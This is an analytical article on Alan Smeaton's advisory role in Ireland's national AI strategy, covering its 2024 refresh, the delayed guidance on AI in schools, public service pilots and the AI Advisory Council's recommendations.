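# Alan Smeaton on Ireland's national AI strategy and its 2024 refresh

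## Ireland's AI strategy and Smeaton's part in advising on it

Alan Smeaton is emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University. In January 2024 the Irish government appointed him to its AI Advisory Council (the Council), a panel of unpaid experts who give ministers independent advice on AI. In August 2026 it appointed him to the board of the new state body that coordinates how Ireland applies European AI law. The policy he advised on dates from July 2021, when the government published Ireland's first national AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*. Ministers updated that strategy on 6 November 2024, in a document usually called the Refresh, and added a broader digital and AI strategy in February 2026. Smeaton has no known review of the strategy as a whole, so anyone who wants his assessment has to assemble it from testimony, interviews, articles and papers he produced with others. These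 vary in how much of the opinion is his own.

### The 2021 strategy

On its *AI – Here for Good* page, the Government of Ireland said it wanted the country to lead internationally in using AI to benefit its economy and society, through a "people-centred, ethical approach". It adopted three principles: put people at the centre when applying AI, stay open to innovations, and govern the technology well enough that people trust it.

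The strategy set out eight strands of work under three headings. Public trust covered AI in society and the governance of AI. Economic and social benefit covered adoption by business and use in public services. The third heading, "enablers", covered research and innovation, education and skills, infrastructure, and implementing the strategy.

In the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's 2023 progress report, *AI – Here for Good*, officials assessed their own work, marking five of the thirteen actions in the first two strands complete and eight in progress. Most of the completed actions involved making an appointment, joining an organisation or publishing a document. The government had named the speech-technology entrepreneur Patricia Scanlon as AI Ambassador in May 2022 and joined the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that promotes responsible use of the technology.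 The national standards authority had published a roadmap for AI standards. AI courses for the general public were still in progress. Work also continued on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI products under a regulator's supervision before selling them, although the 2021 action had only required agencies to investigate the idea.

### What the Refresh changed

In the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Refreshed National AI Strategy* announcement, ministers gave two reasons for the update. The first was that ChatGPT, launched in late 2022, had made generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) available to everyone. The second was that the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, had entered into force in August 2024, so Ireland now knew which rules it would have to apply.

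In the 2024 refresh, the government kept the three headings and the first seven strands, and dropped the eighth, on implementation. It went further than in 2021 on some points, for example by committing to establish a sandbox rather than look into one. The Council, chaired by Scanlon, replaced the single Ambassador. The government's new promises included a study of how AI would affect key sectors of the economy and a "National AI Research Nexus" to connect the country's research centres.

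The full text of *Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024), from the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, contains 35 numbered actions. The table lists the 24 that concern public services, skills, research and trustworthy AI. It shortens department names. "Enterprise" is the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, "Higher Education" is the department for further and higher education, research and science, and "Public Expenditure" is the department responsible for public expenditure and public service reform.

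| Action | Commitment | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Public services** | | |
| 4A | Publish guidelines for responsible use of AI in the public service | Public Expenditure |
| 4B | Investigate AI for delivering services, including through pilot projects | Public Expenditure, all public bodies |
| 4C | Create a safe space where civil and public servants can experiment with AI tools | Public Expenditure, public bodies |
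| 4D | Find and share examples, lessons and best practice | Public Expenditure, public bodies |
| 4E | Make public bodies aware of the support available for adopting AI | Public Expenditure, Enterprise |
| 4F | Recruit AI professionals and retrain existing staff | Public Expenditure, Institute of Public Administration, public bodies |
| **Skills** | | |
| 1C | Make AI literacy part of the literacy and numeracy strategy's implementation plan to 2028 | Education, others as appropriate |
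| 6A | Update the 2022 study of AI skills | Expert Group on Future Skills Needs |
| 6B | Take part in an OECD study of generative AI and small firms' skills needs | Enterprise |
| 6C | Develop AI guidelines for teachers and school leaders; consider AI in curricula | Education |
| 6D | Keep developing AI talent through the state-funded research centres, including PhD funding | Higher Education, Research Ireland |
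| 6E | Expand digital upskilling and reskilling schemes | Higher Education |
| **Research** | | |
| 5A | Create the National AI Research Nexus | Higher Education, Enterprise, Research Ireland, Enterprise Ireland |
| 5B | Promote Irish participation in the EU's AI innovation package | Environment, Higher Education, Enterprise, Enterprise Ireland |
| 5C | Encourage participation in EU and international programmes; support co-funding | Higher Education, Environment, Enterprise, Enterprise Ireland, Research Ireland |
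| 5D | Promote AI research and innovation in the regions | Enterprise, relevant departments and agencies |
| 5E | Review what the Disruptive Technologies Innovation Fund has done for AI | Enterprise, Enterprise Ireland |
| 7A | Complete a review of high-performance computing and implement its recommendations | Higher Education, Enterprise, Public Expenditure, Research Ireland |
| **Trustworthy AI** | | |
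| 1B | Tell the public and businesses about the safeguards in place | Enterprise |
| 2A | Make Ireland a leader in implementing the EU AI Act | Enterprise, other departments, competent authorities |
| 2B | Run a campaign on what the Act and AI standards mean for firms | Enterprise, Enterprise Ireland, IDA Ireland |
| 2C | Implement the roadmap for AI standards | Enterprise, National Standards Authority, Enterprise Ireland, IDA Ireland |
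| 2D | Make Ireland heard in international forums on AI governance | Foreign Affairs, Enterprise, Environment, Higher Education |
| 3H | Establish an AI regulatory sandbox | Enterprise, Enterprise Ireland, IDA Ireland, other public bodies |

None of the 24 actions has its own deadline or budget. Action 1C comes closest to having a deadline, because it is part of a plan for schools that runs to 2028. The surrounding text includes figures for funding already in place, such as €1.9 million a year for CeADAR, the national centre that helps businesses adopt AI, and €370 million allocated so far through the Disruptive Technologies Innovation Fund, 44% of it to projects with an AI component. The Department did not tie any of this money to a numbered action.

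Roughly a third of the commitments are to produce something a reader could later look for, such as a set of guidelines or a working sandbox. Many of the rest are to promote, encourage or raise awareness, and it is hard to see how a department could fail at those. The Refresh sets no date for the research nexus, for example, so a critic who thinks the government is late with it has to use some other measure, such as how quickly people took up the technology.

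### Digital Ireland, February 2026

On 18 February 2026 the government published *Digital Ireland – Connecting our People, Securing our Future*, a general digital strategy to 2030 that covers AI alongside broadband, cyber security and online safety. In the *Introduction* (2026) by the Department of the Taoiseach (prime minister), the government undertook to build on the progress made under *AI – Here for Good* and gave that department the job of driving delivery, with regular reports to a Cabinet committee. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Digital and AI Strategy* page lists the 2021 strategy, the Refresh and the "updated" 2026 strategy without declaring any of them withdrawn, though in practice the newest one now governs.

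The Department of the Taoiseach's *Digital Ireland* repeats several promises from the Refresh, including the sandbox and the expansion of CeADAR. It sets out 20 objectives and 90 deliverables in tables with columns for the timeline and lead department. This stricter format is an improvement on the Refresh, but a smaller one than it looks, because nine of the eleven deliverables in the online safety chapter have "Ongoing" as their timeline.

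AI policy has continued to move towards the centre of government since then. In October 2026, Taoiseach Micheál Martin was bringing his colleagues a plan for a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026).

### Smeaton and the Council

Smeaton's research has applied AI to computer vision, wearable sensors, lifelogging (the continuous digital recording of a person's daily life) and data about how students learn. He was a founding director of Insight, a state-funded data analytics research centre. He is a member of the Royal Irish Academy, which has awarded him its Gold Medal. For seven years he sat on the board of the Irish Research Council, a funding body. In 2024 the government merged the council with Science Foundation Ireland to form Research Ireland, which now funds Insight.

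It is not established whether Smeaton commented publicly on the 2021 strategy when it appeared. His documented part in it starts with the AI Advisory Council, which first met in January 2024 with fourteen members. Two of the others, Barry O'Sullivan and Susan Leavy, also came from the Insight Centre, according to its notice *Profs O'Sullivan, Leavy and Smeaton appointed to AI Advisory Council* (2024). The rest included lawyers, entrepreneurs, a former trade union official and employees of OpenAI and Amazon Web Services.

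The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* lists three jobs for the Council. The Council answers specific requests from the government for advice. It also draws up its own workplan and advises on whatever it considers most pressing. Finally, its members speak in public to demystify AI and promote trustworthy uses of it.

The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment sets out the terms of service in its statement *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government*. Members volunteer their time and serve as individuals with relevant expertise, so they do not speak for their employers. The Council meets at least three times a year and gives its advice to a Cabinet committee, or to individual ministers who ask for it.

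Smeaton and his colleagues could choose some of their own subjects, put their conclusions before the Cabinet committee and repeat them in public. They had no decision-making power and could not spend public money, change a curriculum, issue guidelines to schools or hold a minister to a deadline. They came closest to a delivery role in action 3A of the Refresh, the study of AI's effects on key sectors, for which the government named the Council as jointly responsible with the Department of Enterprise and the national competitiveness council. The Oireachtas AI Committee, a parliamentary committee that has held public hearings since June 2025, evidently found the arrangement too limited. It recommended that the government make the Council permanent and fund it, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*.

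Smeaton had left the Council by August 2026. Enterprise Minister Peter Burke described him as a former member when announcing his appointment to the board of the AI Office of Ireland, which coordinates how the country implements the EU AI Act. It is unclear when he left, but the Council's initial two-year term would have ended in January 2026. Unlike the advisory Council, the seven-member board oversees a statutory body, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026). Its members will serve for five years, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*.

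### Whose opinion is it?

Smeaton's signed articles are the safest evidence of what he thinks, since he chose the subject and the words. Interviews come close, but a journalist picked the questions and cut the answers. When he spoke to the media while on the Council, some optimism about AI came with the role, because public communication was one of the Council's three jobs and its remit was to promote trustworthy AI as well as explain it.

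Smeaton and Leavy addressed the Oireachtas AI Committee in June 2025. The Insight Centre's *Insight members address Joint Oireachtas Committee on AI* (2025) describes both as Insight members. They shared the session, which lasted nearly two and a half hours, with Ciarán Seoighe, deputy chief executive of Research Ireland. The headline claim in The Irish Times' *Impact of AI on Ireland's energy demands* (2025), that AI would raise the country's energy demand less steeply than many people believe, came from Research Ireland, not from Smeaton.

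The Council had its own hearing later that month, where members told politicians that the country had "no easy options", according to The Irish Times' *AI involves 'arms race betweeen nations' with 'no easy option for Ireland'* (2025). A remark from that session can be attributed to Smeaton only where a record names him as the speaker.

Council papers are the weakest evidence of Smeaton's personal view. The Council published its main recommendations in February 2025, with three supplementary papers. *Ireland's AI Advisory Council publishes landmark recommendations*, in Irish Legal News, lists their subjects as the creative sector, education and biometrics. The Council wrote these texts collectively, and its members, who included a senior OpenAI lawyer and a former union official, presumably compromised in drafting them. The education paper is the most likely to reflect Smeaton's thinking,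 because he chaired the education working group. Even that paper records what the Council agreed to say, and he may have wanted stronger or weaker wording.

Smeaton also assesses the strategy as an insider, having advised the ministers responsible for it until 2026. The Refresh names the research centre he helped to found, praises it for producing over 1,000 PhD graduates in ten years, and promises, in action 6D, continued funding for such graduates at centres like it. He is therefore well informed about research funding but also has an interest in it, so any call he makes for more needs support from other sources. But an adviser has little to gain from embarrassing the ministers who appointed him, so his position is a reason to take any criticism he makes of the government's performance more seriously.

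## Schools and skills: the criticism of slow guidance

Smeaton's clearest criticism of the government concerns schools. In action 6C of the Refresh, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment promised AI guidelines for teachers that would build on a set the European Commission published in 2022. Norma Foley, then education minister, had already announced in April 2024 that her officials were working on the guidelines, but teachers did not get them until October 2025.

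### The Council's education paper

Roughly halfway through that wait, in February 2025, the AI Advisory Council published its advice on schools and colleges. Smeaton's six-person working group, which included Leavy and O'Sullivan, drafted *AI and Education* (2025). The five-page paper covers only generative AI, from primary school to university. The Council chose that scope because every teacher and student could now use the tools, which were not designed with young people in mind.

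The members found that some schools and colleges were banning generative AI while others were building it into their teaching, "sometimes within earshot of each other". Without national guidelines, students and parents could not tell what teachers expected of them. Many institutions had made too little progress in training staff. Usage fees made some tools unaffordable, and weak support for Irish left Gaelscoileanna (Irish-medium schools) with a poor service or none.

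The Council quoted action 6C in full and commented that the "importance and urgency" of carrying it out could not be overstated. Public servants had had interim AI guidelines since early 2024, but these were general principles, and the Council wanted something written for education. It made four recommendations to the government:

1. Publish coordinated guidelines for the different levels of education, with practical examples as well as principles, and update them quickly as the technology changes.
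2. Lead AI literacy training for educators at every level and make it a core part of their professional development.
3. Make generative AI tools private, secure and free for all teachers and students, and deal with the lack of support for Irish.
4. Once the guidelines are out, bring teachers, parents, students, policymakers and technology companies into a national conversation, and monitor how students' use of AI affects education.

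The Council asked for consistency but also wanted each school or college to be free to set its own policy, even if the results conflicted. On the day the paper came out, Smeaton discussed this balance in The Irish Times' *Schools told to prepare for AI in class* (2025). He said the Council had "regularly been told" that the guidelines were imminent. He sympathised with officials trying to "jump on a moving train", but said that a "complete vacuum" from above would lead schools and individual teachers to write their own rules. He wanted more structure, with "a balance between top down and bottom up".

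Some teachers thought the Council had prolonged the wait for guidance. In TeachNet's *Unpacking the Irish AI Advisory Council Report*, a reviewer welcomed the Council's paper but called it a broad framework that lacked the practical detail teachers urgently needed. The criticism is fair, although writing that detail was the Department's job.

### The argument from detection

Smeaton had made a fuller case under his own name three months earlier, in Insight's *AI is coming to the classroom* (2024). He argued that a ban on AI is unenforceable, and therefore pointless, because software cannot reliably spot AI-written text. He thought traditional written exams were a poor solution because they disadvantaged some students and tested a form of communication that no career uses. He said teachers should instead change what they assess and make AI part of the work, for example by having students build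 a chatbot for their course, debate with it and grade it. He added that AI literacy was now "mandatory", and proposed shared national hosting so that institutions could all access the tools. The Council later added the demand for teacher training.

His only evidence on detection was a figure for OpenAI's own detector. He wrote that OpenAI gave up on the tool after it correctly identified at most 26% of AI-written text. OpenAI withdrew it in 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about later commercial detectors. The Council went further, writing without any supporting citation that detection methods "do not and will not work".

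The argument is stronger if it starts from what a school would do with a detector's results. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of honest essays and the school acted on every flag, it would accuse ten in every thousand honest students, who would struggle to prove their innocence. Even a correct flag would not by itself show that a student had broken the rules of the Leaving Certificate, the final school exam that largely decides college entry. The State Examinations Commission, which runs the exam, requires students to reference AI-generated material in their coursework, so the offence is hiding the use of AI. Smeaton's practical conclusion that schools cannot rely on software to police AI therefore holds even if detectors have improved a good deal since 2023.

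The argument that bans are pointless because detection is weak works for homework but not for supervised exams. Smeaton's objections to exams are about fairness and relevance, so a school could accept everything he says about detectors and respond by holding more exams. Davis (2026), in *AI didn't break universities, it exposed them*, gives him some support by questioning whether essays ever measured critical thinking. But that is a reason to replace the essay, and a supervised test might be as good a replacement as a task built around AI.

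Colleges have mostly come to agree with Smeaton. The Higher Education Authority rejected a "purely technical or compliance-driven" response in *Gen AI in Higher Education Teaching and Learning Sectoral Perspectives* (2025), which drew on ten focus groups and a summit of college leaders. This support is not quite independent, because in the national principles for colleges, *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning*, O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues thank Smeaton, Leavy and Barry O'Sullivan for their help.

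### From promise to taskforce

Schools had to wait much longer than Smeaton was led to expect.

- **1 April 2024:** Foley announced the guidelines. In the Department of Education's *Minister Foley pledges commitment to establishing guidelines on the use of AI* (2024), she said she wanted pupils to benefit from generative AI without depending on it to think for them.
- **6 November 2024:** The government repeated the promise as action 6C.
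- **21 February 2025:** The Council published its paper, and Smeaton complained of the vacuum.
- **End of March 2025:** The Department missed its own target for sending guidance to schools. It then promised publication "in the coming weeks", according to the Irish Examiner's *Teachers and students in 'AI-limbo' without official guidelines*.
- **8 May 2025:** The Department committed itself to a taskforce on AI in teaching, learning and assessment.
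- **September 2025:** Schools began teaching revised Leaving Certificate subjects, with project work worth 40% of the grade. They still had no guidance.
- **21 October 2025:** The guidance came out, nearly seven months after the missed target, as the Department of Education and Youth's *Minister McEntee welcomes new national guidance on the use of AI* (2025) records.
- **April 2026:** A new minister, Hildegarde Naughton, announced the taskforce in the Department of Education and Youth's *AI in Schools External Advisory Taskforce to be established* (2026), eleven months after the Department had promised it.
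- **14 May 2026:** This was the date set for the taskforce's first meeting, according to ICAIRE (2026), a research centre with a seat on it. It is unclear whether the taskforce has published anything since.

About a month before the guidance appeared, Smeaton returned to the subject in the Irish Farmers Journal article *Teachers are concerned as AI policy falls short*. He said the lack of guidelines had led to "very uneven treatment of AI across schools". He was less worried about colleges, because they had guidelines and were training their staff, although a student could still have one lecturer who used ChatGPT at nine o'clock and another who banned it at ten. The article also quotes a complaint that the "wheels are turning very slowly", but it does not name the speaker, who may not be Smeaton.

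Other evidence supports his point about unevenness. Marcus-Quinn and McCoy (2025), in *Future proofing schools*, found that schools had been left to work out for themselves how far to use AI. According to the Irish Examiner's *Schools 'ill-equipped to deal with artificial intelligence'*, they examined the technology policies of more than 50 of the largest second-level schools, and only 11% had a policy current for 2024/25.

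Teachers also did what Smeaton had predicted. Hickey reported in *When Teachers Lead Because Government Won't* that the Irish Science Teachers' Association wrote its own AI guidance because there was no official version. A week before the Department published its guidance, the consultant Rita Bateson warned of a "homework apocalypse" in Trinity College Dublin's *Irish schools face a 'homework apocalypse' because of unregulated AI* (2025). Hickey trains teachers in AI and Bateson's company advises schools on it, so both had something to gain from a sense of urgency. The policy survey is better evidence, but it shows only that schools were unprepared. Nobody appears to have measured how the delay affected students.

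The Department eventually adopted the Council's proposal for guidelines that officials could revise quickly, but it could have done so a year earlier. It could say in its defence that AI was changing too fast for anyone to write lasting rules. Only five months after the Irish guidance came out, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026) replaced the guidelines on which Ireland had based it. The Council's proposal had already allowed for such changes.

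### What schools got

The Department of Education and Youth's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2025) meets much of the Council's first recommendation. It is a "living document" with seven ethical requirements and sixteen short examples, such as rewriting a passage at several reading levels or drafting a school newsletter. In nearly all the examples, a teacher or principal uses the AI tool. The guidance covers students' own use more briefly, mainly through a warning about age limits, some questions for teachers to consider and a reference to the rules on exam coursework.

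The guidance is not binding, as the law firm RDJ noted in *AI In Education* (2026), and the Department told schools they did not need a separate AI policy. This gives schools the local choice Smeaton wanted, but little of the structure. He is not known to have commented publicly on the finished document. The Department planned a revised edition for 2026, but it is unclear whether one has appeared.

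For training, the Department offered a self-paced introductory course, videos and tailored help for schools that apply for it. All of this is optional, and the Department's secretary general addressed the guidance to teachers "who choose to use AI". The Council had wanted training to be a core part of every educator's professional development. In a May 2025 survey by the Teachers' Union of Ireland (TUI), 93% of the 1,000 members who replied said the Department needed to provide training.

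The Department did least about access, promising neither free tools nor better support for Irish. It advised teachers to keep personal data out of AI tools and, where a tool's terms were unclear, to assume that anything they typed could become public. That is sensible advice for using commercial products, but the Council had asked the state to provide private tools. Smeaton's example was the University of Michigan, which he said gave 100,000 students and staff access to several AI models through a private cloud. He admitted he did not know who could host an Irish equivalent.

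Some pupils lack the equipment to use even a free chatbot. In November 2026, speakers at a teachers' union conference said the growing need for laptops was making inequality worse, according to The Irish Times' *'Disconnect' between new Leaving Cert curriculum and resources needed to teach subjects* (2026).

The taskforce comes closest to the national conversation that the Council proposed in its fourth recommendation, but it is narrower. The Department gave priority to unions, school managers and state education agencies, and did not list parents, students or technology companies among these groups. Monitoring has begun, at least for exams, as the State Examinations Commission has hired the University of Limerick to study how generative AI affects assessment. In action 6C, the government promised little more than to "consider" AI's place in curricula, and the taskforce will roughly do that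 by looking at how to strengthen students' AI literacy.

### The case for keeping AI out

Alan Curran, a secondary teacher and Social Democrats councillor in Galway, thinks the Department was wrong to encourage AI before its risks were under control. In *AI is a threat to the essence of education*, published in The Irish Times, he criticises one of the Department's examples, in which students suggest ideas and an AI tool sorts them into a mind map. He argues that sorting ideas is the kind of critical thinking Ireland redesigned its curriculum to teach, and asks why a machine should do it. He also doubts that overworked teachers will check everything the tools produce, and fears a system in which students submit AI-written work and get AI-written grades.

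Curran and Smeaton both think many students will use AI whatever the rules are. Smeaton would therefore redesign the work around it, while Curran wants to protect an exam system he considers as objective and fair as any. Their underlying disagreement is about whether students who do a task with AI still learn what the task was meant to teach.

The unions complain more specifically about the new Leaving Certificate projects, which count for 40% of a student's grade. Students do them over an extended period, with plenty of opportunity to use AI unseen. Teachers have to judge whether the work is genuine, yet 86% of respondents to the TUI survey thought it would be difficult to tell a student's work from AI's, and 85% saw AI as a threat to fairness. A teacher's mistake in either direction could affect who gets a college place. The survey records the opinions of members who chose to reply and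 does not measure how much students cheat. The TUI accepted AI where it complements a teacher's work, and asked for robust assessment procedures and equal access to the technology.

This objection is awkward for Smeaton, who is not known to have commented on the 40% rule. He favours project-based learning because students build their own knowledge with a teacher's coaching, but it is easier for a student to use a chatbot to do an unsupervised project than an exam. His argument holds only if students cannot complete the projects well without understanding them, and he only briefly suggests what such projects would look like.

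His evidence that AI helps students is thin too. He described 142 Dublin City University undergraduates who used AI in a data analytics module and asked it for course summaries, recaps of missed lectures and explanations of technical terms. These requests show what students wanted, but a sceptic could read them as attempts to avoid effort. A contributor to The Irish Times' *University students who always turn to AI to fix things* (2026) argued that getting stuck and reading at length used to be part of studying, and that universities now have to teach this "friction" on purpose.

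A trial could settle part of the dispute if it compared classes taught with and without AI and then tested everyone without it, preferably some months later. Northern Ireland went ahead with weaker evidence. Its Education Authority used a supplier-funded study to support a rollout of AI tools to schools, but the study recorded participants' beliefs and did not measure learning, according to Slugger O'Toole's *AI in NI schools* (2026).

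Researchers would need a different test for whether the projects are fair. They could give examiners a mix of projects done with and without AI and see whether the examiners could tell them apart or marked them differently. They could also compare students' project marks with their supervised exam marks. If project marks rose sharply while exam marks stayed flat, the unions would have a strong case for reducing the 40%, though some gap is natural because projects and exams test different skills.

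### Jobs and adult AI literacy

Smeaton's views on work are more optimistic. In September 2023, in RTÉ's *What jobs won't disappear due to AI?*, he said that major new technologies almost always create more jobs than they destroy. He thought the safest jobs were those that draw on creativity, emotion, experience and wisdom, and he gave graphic design as an example because image generators needed a skilled person to direct them. That was a weak basis for a forecast, since it depended on what the tools of 2023 could not yet do. A year later he wrote only that "some form of job transformation" was likely. In the Refresh, the government estimated that AI would affect about a third of Irish employment, more often by complementing workers than by replacing them. It said it had asked the Council to examine the question.

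His recommendation has held up better than the forecast. He told RTÉ that Ireland needed a "very large, broad education aimed at the public" about AI, and that workers should expect to keep learning throughout their careers. The efforts listed in the Refresh a year later were small by that standard. They included 528 places on specialised AI courses and a public engagement programme that had reached 45,000 people since 2021, less than 1% of the population. In 2025 Smeaton also said that some employers had "done nothing" to train their staff in AI literacy, which the EU AI Act had required of companies that use AI since February of that year.

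Leavy made a similar argument for children to the Oireachtas AI Committee in June 2025. According to UCD's *Oireachtas committee hears need for national strategy on AI literacy* (2025), she called for a strategy for primary and secondary schools that would settle how they teach AI and ensure equal access to devices and services. She had helped to draft the Council's paper, so her support for it was not independent, but she was more cautious about generative AI tools. The Council wanted them to be free for all students, whereas Leavy asked what access to language models, "if any", schools needed. Action 1C of the Refresh, the closest existing commitment to her proposal, covers AI literacy but not devices or services, which are the expensive part.

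## Public services and research funding

Smeaton has said much less in public about government services and research funding than about schools. He appeared alongside Research Ireland at the June 2025 parliamentary hearing, but The Irish Times quoted only Seoighe and Leavy from it. He has made no known comment on the government's AI pilots, police facial recognition or data centres. The AI Advisory Council advised ministers on most of these subjects while he was a member, but its advice was collective.

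### The Council's advice of February 2025

The AI Advisory Council made recommendations in six areas. Its section on education condensed the paper by Smeaton's working group. The members said nobody yet knew how AI would affect the total demand for labour, and they asked the government to pay for an "AI Observatory" that would publish current data on jobs, skills, investment and public attitudes. For the creative sector, they wanted ministers to examine whether copyright law was adequate for AI and to consider a ban on deepfakes of people who had not consented.

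For business, the Council thought Ireland should aim to lead in applied AI. It proposed a campus for AI start-ups, like Station F in Paris, and panels of outside experts, like Innovate UK's, to speed up funding decisions. It also wanted testbeds in several industries at once and a central AI Office to coordinate strategy and policy across all departments. Ministers have only partly met that last request, because the new AI Office has the narrower job of coordinating how Ireland implements EU rules, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

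The Council named no sum for research and wrote mostly about turning it into products. Smeaton has expressed a different concern, summarised in a caption to his May 2024 article on large language models, listed on RTÉ's *Alan Smeaton* page, as "big tech companies are now focusing on deploying AI and not on understanding it". The remark is about companies, so it is not good evidence of his views on Irish research budgets.

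The Council thought Ireland could host data centres for inference, the everyday running of finished AI models, while training usually happens in specialised facilities abroad. But Ireland would first have to deal with its shortage of clean power, since grid constraints had already halted expansion. Data centres used about 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. The Council proposed an "AI Energy Council" to find bottlenecks, speed up renewables and lead a public discussion about nuclear power. It also wanted the state to make health data and media archives available for AI development, with privacy safeguards and preferential access for companies that are based in Ireland or the EU or do substantial research there.

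An expert witness told an Oireachtas committee in June 2026 that the AI train was leaving the station but Ireland "does not need to get on it". Government policy on data centres would put binding climate targets further out of reach, according to the Irish Examiner's *Growth of AI data centres a 'generated arms-race type narrative'*. The Council's case for more data centres partly supports this concern, because it depends on clean power that Ireland does not yet have. More data centres would not necessarily help researchers either, since one that answers chatbot queries for a multinational's customers does not give an Irish university computing power to train its own models.

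The section called "Biometrics & the Public Service" is almost entirely about facial recognition by An Garda Síochána, the national police. The Council took no position on whether the police should have the technology. It set out four conditions in case the government decided that they should:

- **Law:** Primary legislation would state the legal basis, the permitted uses and how the police may compile databases of faces.
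- **Procurement:** The state would draw up special purchasing rules with help from AI experts.
- **Testing:** Independent experts would test the tools before any purchase, in real Irish policing conditions and on all demographic groups.
- **Auditing:** Independent auditors would check the system regularly once it was in use.

The testing condition is the most demanding. A tool that accurately matches clear, well-lit photographs may do much worse on street footage, or on groups underrepresented in its training data, and the supplier's own figures might not show this.

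Ministers welcomed the advice without committing to act on it. In the Government of Ireland's *Ireland’s AI Advisory Council Report to Government* (2025), Peter Burke promised that the government would consider it, and Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI, promised it "full consideration".

### Pilots in the public service

The Council said little about everyday services. It wanted the government to lead by example and "fully integrate AI into its operations", preferably with systems designed for Irish needs. The Refresh had been more modest, offering guidelines, pilots and a safe space for experiments.

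The Department of Public Expenditure published the guidelines in May 2025, six months after the Refresh and five months before the guidelines for teachers appeared. Officials described the pilots to the Oireachtas AI Committee that October, according to the Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence not the 'the be all and end all'*. Marianne Cassidy, the assistant secretary in charge of public service transformation, said that public bodies had run 30 to 40 pilots, with results ranging from positive to negative. The output was poor where the data was in bad order. She named the Revenue Commissioners, who collect taxes, and the Department of Agriculture as the furthest ahead. The committee heard that the Department of Agriculture was using AI with certain grant applications.

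The government has therefore kept its promises on guidelines and pilots. It is unclear whether it created the safe space, or how many pilots became permanent services. The number of pilots is a poor measure of progress because it includes those that failed, and because pilots range from trials of a note-taking tool to new ways of processing claims.

Practitioners at the National AI Leadership Forum in September 2025 said AI adoption was uneven, with some agencies and hospitals experimenting while others held back (ADAPT, *National AI Leadership Forum Report*, 2025). The forum brought together more than 100 people from government, business, universities and civil society. Contributors knew of only one Irish hospital that used AI to read clinical images, although such tools were reportedly very accurate. Participants blamed purchasing rules too complex for small suppliers, inconsistent cyber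 security standards and unclear governance. These are anonymous opinions, and ADAPT, a state-funded AI research centre, warned readers not to treat them as statements of fact. The forum's proposals included a public register of the AI systems that public bodies use and a few independently evaluated showcase projects.

### The case for going slowly, and Estonia's example

Barry Lowry, the government's chief information officer, told the October hearing that it was "really important we don't get infatuated" with AI. He argued that the state has to serve everyone, so it must design systems with the most vulnerable users in mind and should consult more than just technologists. He also saw AI as only one of several ways to improve a service.

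Smeaton's example was a chatbot for people who want to start a business, which officials tried out on students at Dublin City University. The designers thought they had taken account of everything, but the students who were serious about starting a business found it patronising and too eager to help. The mistake did little harm in a pilot, but a similar one in a welfare service could put people off claiming money they needed.

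Regina Connolly, a professor of information systems at the same university, argues for more ambition in the Irish Examiner's *AI and the next chapter of Ireland’s public service*. She writes that Estonia uses AI to anticipate what citizens need, for example by checking whether they qualify for benefits and reminding them about renewals. Irish civil servants still spend hours re-entering data and reconciling records held on incompatible systems. She thinks Ireland has the skills and the ethical frameworks but lacks coordination and leadership. The strongest argument for the Estonian approach is that delay also harms people, because those who do not know about a benefit do not claim it.

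Lowry conceded that Estonia and the Scandinavian countries were ahead of Ireland in digital public services, though he claimed a lead for Ireland's planned digital wallet. Connolly warns that a welfare algorithm that wrongly accuses people of fraud would damage trust in institutions. They differ mainly over urgency, but the main obstacle is the data, and neither caution nor leadership would remove it quickly. A state can only tell people what they are entitled to if its records are accurate and connected, and Lowry was merely "hopeful" that citizens would have access to electronic health records by the end of 2030. Ireland could safely hurry to improve and connect its records while remaining careful about chatbots.

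The National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the government on long-term policy, took a position between the two in April 2026. NESC's *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026) recommends starting from a clearly defined need, as Lowry would, but also using AI to transform services instead of just automating existing practices. It calls for continuous monitoring and evaluation, so that evidence from real use informs decisions.

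NESC is less useful for checking whether the government has kept its promises. It chose to take a "broad, high-level view" of AI, and its overview sets out principles but does not assess the government's record. It is also not fully independent. Employers, unions, farmers, charities and environmental groups have seats, but its chairman is the secretary general of the Department of the Taoiseach, which oversees the 2026 digital strategy.

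Public servants may worry more about their jobs than about the pace of reform. According to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026), Micheál Martin said in October 2026 that AI would not bring about "displacement" in the public service and announced a forum on its effects at work. His assurance was firmer than the Council's advice, which treated the overall effect on jobs as unknown.

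### AI PREMie, the Irish success story

The Insight Centre reports that someone at the June 2025 hearing, whom it does not name, cited AI PREMie as an example of Irish success in AI. The tool deals with pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that can cause dangerously high blood pressure. It affects about one expectant mother in twelve, and the only cure is to deliver the baby. Doctors still diagnose it by measuring blood pressure and testing urine, which makes it hard to tell which cases will become life-threatening (Insight, 2024). Many women therefore spend the rest of their pregnancy in a specialist hospital that may be far from home.

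Patricia Maguire, a biochemist at University College Dublin, leads the team that developed the tool. It uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk from biomarkers in her blood and clinical and demographic information. Doctors can use the estimate to decide whom to watch most closely. UCD (2025) says the aim is to diagnose patients earlier and more accurately and to suit treatment to the individual.

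Reports differ on when Dublin maternity hospitals began testing the preeclampsia diagnostic tool. In October 2023, UCD's *Preeclampsia diagnostic tool scoops AI Innovation prize* said that three of them were already piloting it. Four months later, TechBuzz Ireland's *Researchers led by University College Dublin could save tens of thousands* (2024) described trials in Dublin maternity hospitals as planned for later that year. They may refer to different stages of testing. No known figures show how often the tool was right in those hospitals, or whether mothers and babies did better because of it, so the claim that it will save lives is still the team's expectation.

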